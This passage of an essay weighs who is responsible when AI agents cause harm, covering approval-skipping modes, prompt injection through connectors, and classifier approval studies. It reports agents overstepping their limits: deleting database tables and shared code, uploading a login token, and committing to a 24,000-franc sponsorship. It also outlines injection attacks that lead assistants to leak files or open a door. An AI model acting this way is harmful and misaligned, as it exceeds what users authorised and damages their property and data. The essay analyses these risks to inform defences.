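Claude Code has a mode like the one the engineer used. According to Anthropic's documentation, the option that starts it has "dangerously" in its name. The first time a user starts the mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility, and the program closes if they decline. Anthropic advises using the mode only in an isolated environment, such as a sandbox without internet access, and warns that it offers "no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions".

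The mode did what its documentation described, so there is no vulnerability. There might be one if the mode had started without her choosing it, for instance through a settings file in a project she had downloaded. Anthropic makes Claude Code ignore such a file if it tries to turn on this mode, and a bug that bypassed that protection would be an ordinary flaw. An earlier flaw in Claude Code's confirmation step received the number CVE-2025-55284.

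*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a similar real case with a luckier ending. Three developers on one team had turned off approvals on machines that could reach live databases, and two of their agents deleted tables in those databases. Both tables were temporary, and the developers had meant to rebuild them. The company recorded no incident because nothing was lost and the work was authorised, but its controls would not have distinguished a temporary table from a vital one.

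Salomon and colleagues want security teams to record this kind of exposure as an "agentic posture vulnerability". The exposure must last beyond a single event, apply to work the agent is expected to do, and let the agent cause a serious effect. That effect must also go beyond what someone authorised, lack a required check, or leave too little evidence to trace it. The engineer's laptop would qualify. The entry stays open until somebody narrows the access, adds the missing control or formally accepts the risk. The word "vulnerability" is unfortunate, because no maker is expected to issue a patch, but the record is useful because it gives the problem an owner, here the employer.

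Ordinary care would have been enough, and the engineer needed to take it only once. The usual advice is to run unattended coding agents in a sandbox, limit their network access and keep passwords away from them (Willison, 2026). Doing this is much easier than judging hundreds of prompts correctly.

Most of the duty to change therefore falls on the employer. It could give engineers read-only access to live data by default, and Anthropic lets administrators block the mode. Anthropic has a duty too, though a smaller one, because misuse is foreseeable. By its count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in this mode. Once a user accepts the warning dialog, Claude Code skips it in later sessions. On Linux and macOS, it refuses to start the mode with full system rights unless it detects a sandbox. Since it can sometimes detect one, it could repeat the warning whenever it doesn't.

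If a colleague had set up the laptop and clicked through the dialog, the employer might reasonably dispute whether the engineer ever accepted the risk. The wording of her request matters too, because the agent arguably did its job if she asked it to delete "old data" but exceeded its task if she named the test tables.

That second fact affects who should bear the loss. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), the agent's provider should answer for "out-of-scope execution", and the account holder for "knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations". Both could describe this case. Yao argues that an informed, specific waiver can increase the user's share of the fault without excusing every design. Here the employer should bear most or all of the loss, and its contract with the maker probably provides for that. The employer would have a weak case for making the engineer pay, because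 it gave her the password and left the mode available.

### The best case for holding users responsible

No one knows how to stop prompt injection reliably. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, David C of the NCSC advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Somebody has to decide whether the risk is worth taking, and users know best how useful an agent is to them.

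Many users want broad access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of Claude Code's users had used the mode that skips approvals or told the program not to ask again about commands. If a maker doesn't offer broad access, customers may choose a less careful competitor that does.

Connector makers also can't see what else a user has installed, as MCP's designers intended. According to their architecture document, reproduced in Glama's *Architecture*, connectors should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" each other. Most makers therefore have nothing to repair. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) covers 1,360 connectors, of which 370 had at least one tool that could help an attacker steal data through an agent, but only two had everything the attack needed.

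*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) firmly concludes from premises like these that users who agree to the terms take on responsibility for safe use, while the provider is responsible only for serious bugs. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, is more moderate. It calls security a shared responsibility, but adds that the potential damage grows with the permissions a user has granted.

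These arguments are convincing in the engineer's case but much weaker in the furniture seller's, partly because the argument about connectors defends only the connectors' makers from blame. According to Model Context Protocol, the program that runs the agent, called the host, manages the connections and enforces consent. The host had information about both the marketplace and the lock. The specification also requires hosts to get explicit consent before using any tool, although it acknowledges that the standard itself can't enforce this.

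The lack of a cure for prompt injection doesn't settle who is at fault either. A host could block actions based on where the instructions came from, as Office does with macros when it can't tell whether they are safe. For example, it could refuse to open a door in response to any marketplace message, regardless of the message's content.

Macros were also documented and useful, and users enabled them with a click, but Microsoft still changed the default. The furniture seller wanted an assistant that answered buyers and opened the door. She had no use for one that let buyers open the door, just as office workers had no use for strangers' macros.

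OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which also persist. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that scams exploit human weaknesses, while prompt injection exploits a weakness in the model. People can learn to recognise scams, but users can't teach the model to recognise an injection. OpenAI's advice to users is still sensible: use the agent without logging in where possible, check confirmation requests, and give specific instructions.

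mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* offers a better comparison, with malware. Nobody reports each new virus as a flaw in Windows, and on this view nobody should treat each successful injection as a vulnerability. That sounds like a defence of the makers, but the essay's reason is that the maker chose how much power to give the agent, and "Vendors make choices which users are forced to live with". It is a good argument for closing some reports while still asking for a different design.

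### Where macros are a poor guide

A macro runs the same code every time, so a company can examine it, sign it and trust it afterwards. An agent chooses its actions to suit the task. Salomon and colleagues point out that the same settings may lead to a changed database in one session and a leaked password in another.

Agents can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic says its internal log of such incidents includes an agent that deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Yao cites a New York Times case in which a man asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Microsoft's block works because dangerous macros come from outside, but checking where the text came from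 would not have prevented the sponsorship or the token upload.

This unpredictability has led to talk of a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies it to agents because neither the developer nor the user can predict what an agent will do, so it is hard to blame either. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes a version that can arise inside organisations even if nobody is careless, when staff still have the authority to approve an agent's work but there is too much of it for them to check.

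The gap is narrower than it sounds, because the maker and the employer could both predict that agents with a live password would sometimes delete the wrong thing, even if nobody could have predicted that this agent would delete that particular week of orders. Yao accepts that a general kind of failure can be foreseeable, but points out that this doesn't show how to divide the fault. The cheapest cost avoider test can help divide it.

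The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. *n* connectors form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two connectors form 1 pair, twelve form 66 and twenty form 190. No user could consider 190 warnings. But the app doesn't need to examine every pair if each connector is labelled for Meta's three properties, which takes only 60 labels for twenty connectors.

The most serious difference is how much usefulness a block would remove. Hardly anyone needs a macro from a stranger, but a dental practice needs an assistant that can answer new patients, who are strangers. David C mentions one proposed remedy whose author admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record. A complete block would make the dental assistant safe but nearly useless, whereas the furniture seller would lose very little if messages from buyers could never open her door.

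### What each default would cost

| Default | Dental practice | Front door | Engineer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the combination until someone unlocks it | Stops the theft, but also the assistant's main job | Stops the burglary unless she unlocks it | No effect | People who need it unlock it and lose the protection |
| Separate sessions | Stops the theft if the session that reads email can't open the files | Stops the burglary | No effect | Tasks that need both sides become awkward |
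| Confirm only outgoing actions | Asks before sending the list | Asks before opening the door | No effect once she skips approvals | People approve out of habit |
| Sandbox | Little help, because the assistant needs the inbox and files | Little help | Saves the orders if the password stays outside | The agent can't do work that needs what is outside |
| Administrator control | Helps if the practice has an administrator | Nobody to do it | Her employer could block the mode | Staff time, and delays for everyone else |
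| Automatic approval by a classifier | Might stop the theft | Might stop the burglary | No effect, because the mode skips it | Some wrong approvals and some wrong refusals |

None of these defaults can protect someone who turns them off, which is why the engineer's case depends so much on her employer.

Sessions can be separated more finely than the table suggests. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a small program and runs it under strict rules. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from, so a stranger's text can't silently change the commands. The protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. But somebody has to write the rules, and a rule that is safe for one practice may stop another from doing its normal work.

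Confirmation works best if the app rarely asks. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific work in which agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because a silent change to an agent's settings could widen its permissions. Reading never needs approval. This suits scientists looking through logs, but not a general assistant that also reads web pages, because web requests can leak data.

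The newest option is to have a classifier model approve actions instead of the user. Anthropic made this the default for Claude Code on most plans in August 2026 and has since extended it to the rest. Routine reads and edits in the working folder go ahead without review, and the classifier checks most other actions. When Claude Code sends the request itself, the classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so hostile text in those pages and files can't reach it directly.

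Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working on a practice project and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that probably doesn't explain all of the large gap between them and the classifier.

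Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its models with the classifier on. This is weaker evidence for the classifier than it looks, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models with approvals skipped. The test also covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times, and the attackers had tuned them against an older model. Attackers usually do much better when they can adapt to the defence.

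Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found much higher error rates in an independent test without an attacker. They gave three coding agents 128 routine jobs, such as deleting old files, and checked which actions went beyond what the user was entitled to change. They then added a sentence to each request stating which files the agent could touch and whose they were, and had the classifiers judge the same actions again.

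| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Approved once the scope was stated | Blocked once the scope was stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% | 2% |

The percentages are rough. Claude Code's figure is based on 24 out-of-scope actions, and the classifier wrongly approved 13, 10 and 16 of them in three rounds of judging. Yang and colleagues also used the answer key to write the added sentences, so the improved figures are close to the best achievable.

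The two sets of results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Anthropic's test used obviously dangerous commands. In Yang's, an action might be wrong only because the file belonged to a colleague. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read, so a classifier had no stated limit to enforce. Stronger models did not reliably do better.

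When Yang and colleagues reran the jobs with the limits stated from the start, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. If the engineer had named the test tables in her request, the agent would probably have left the orders alone. Few people think to state such limits, but an app could ask for them before starting any job that deletes things. That would take one question instead of dozens of approvals.
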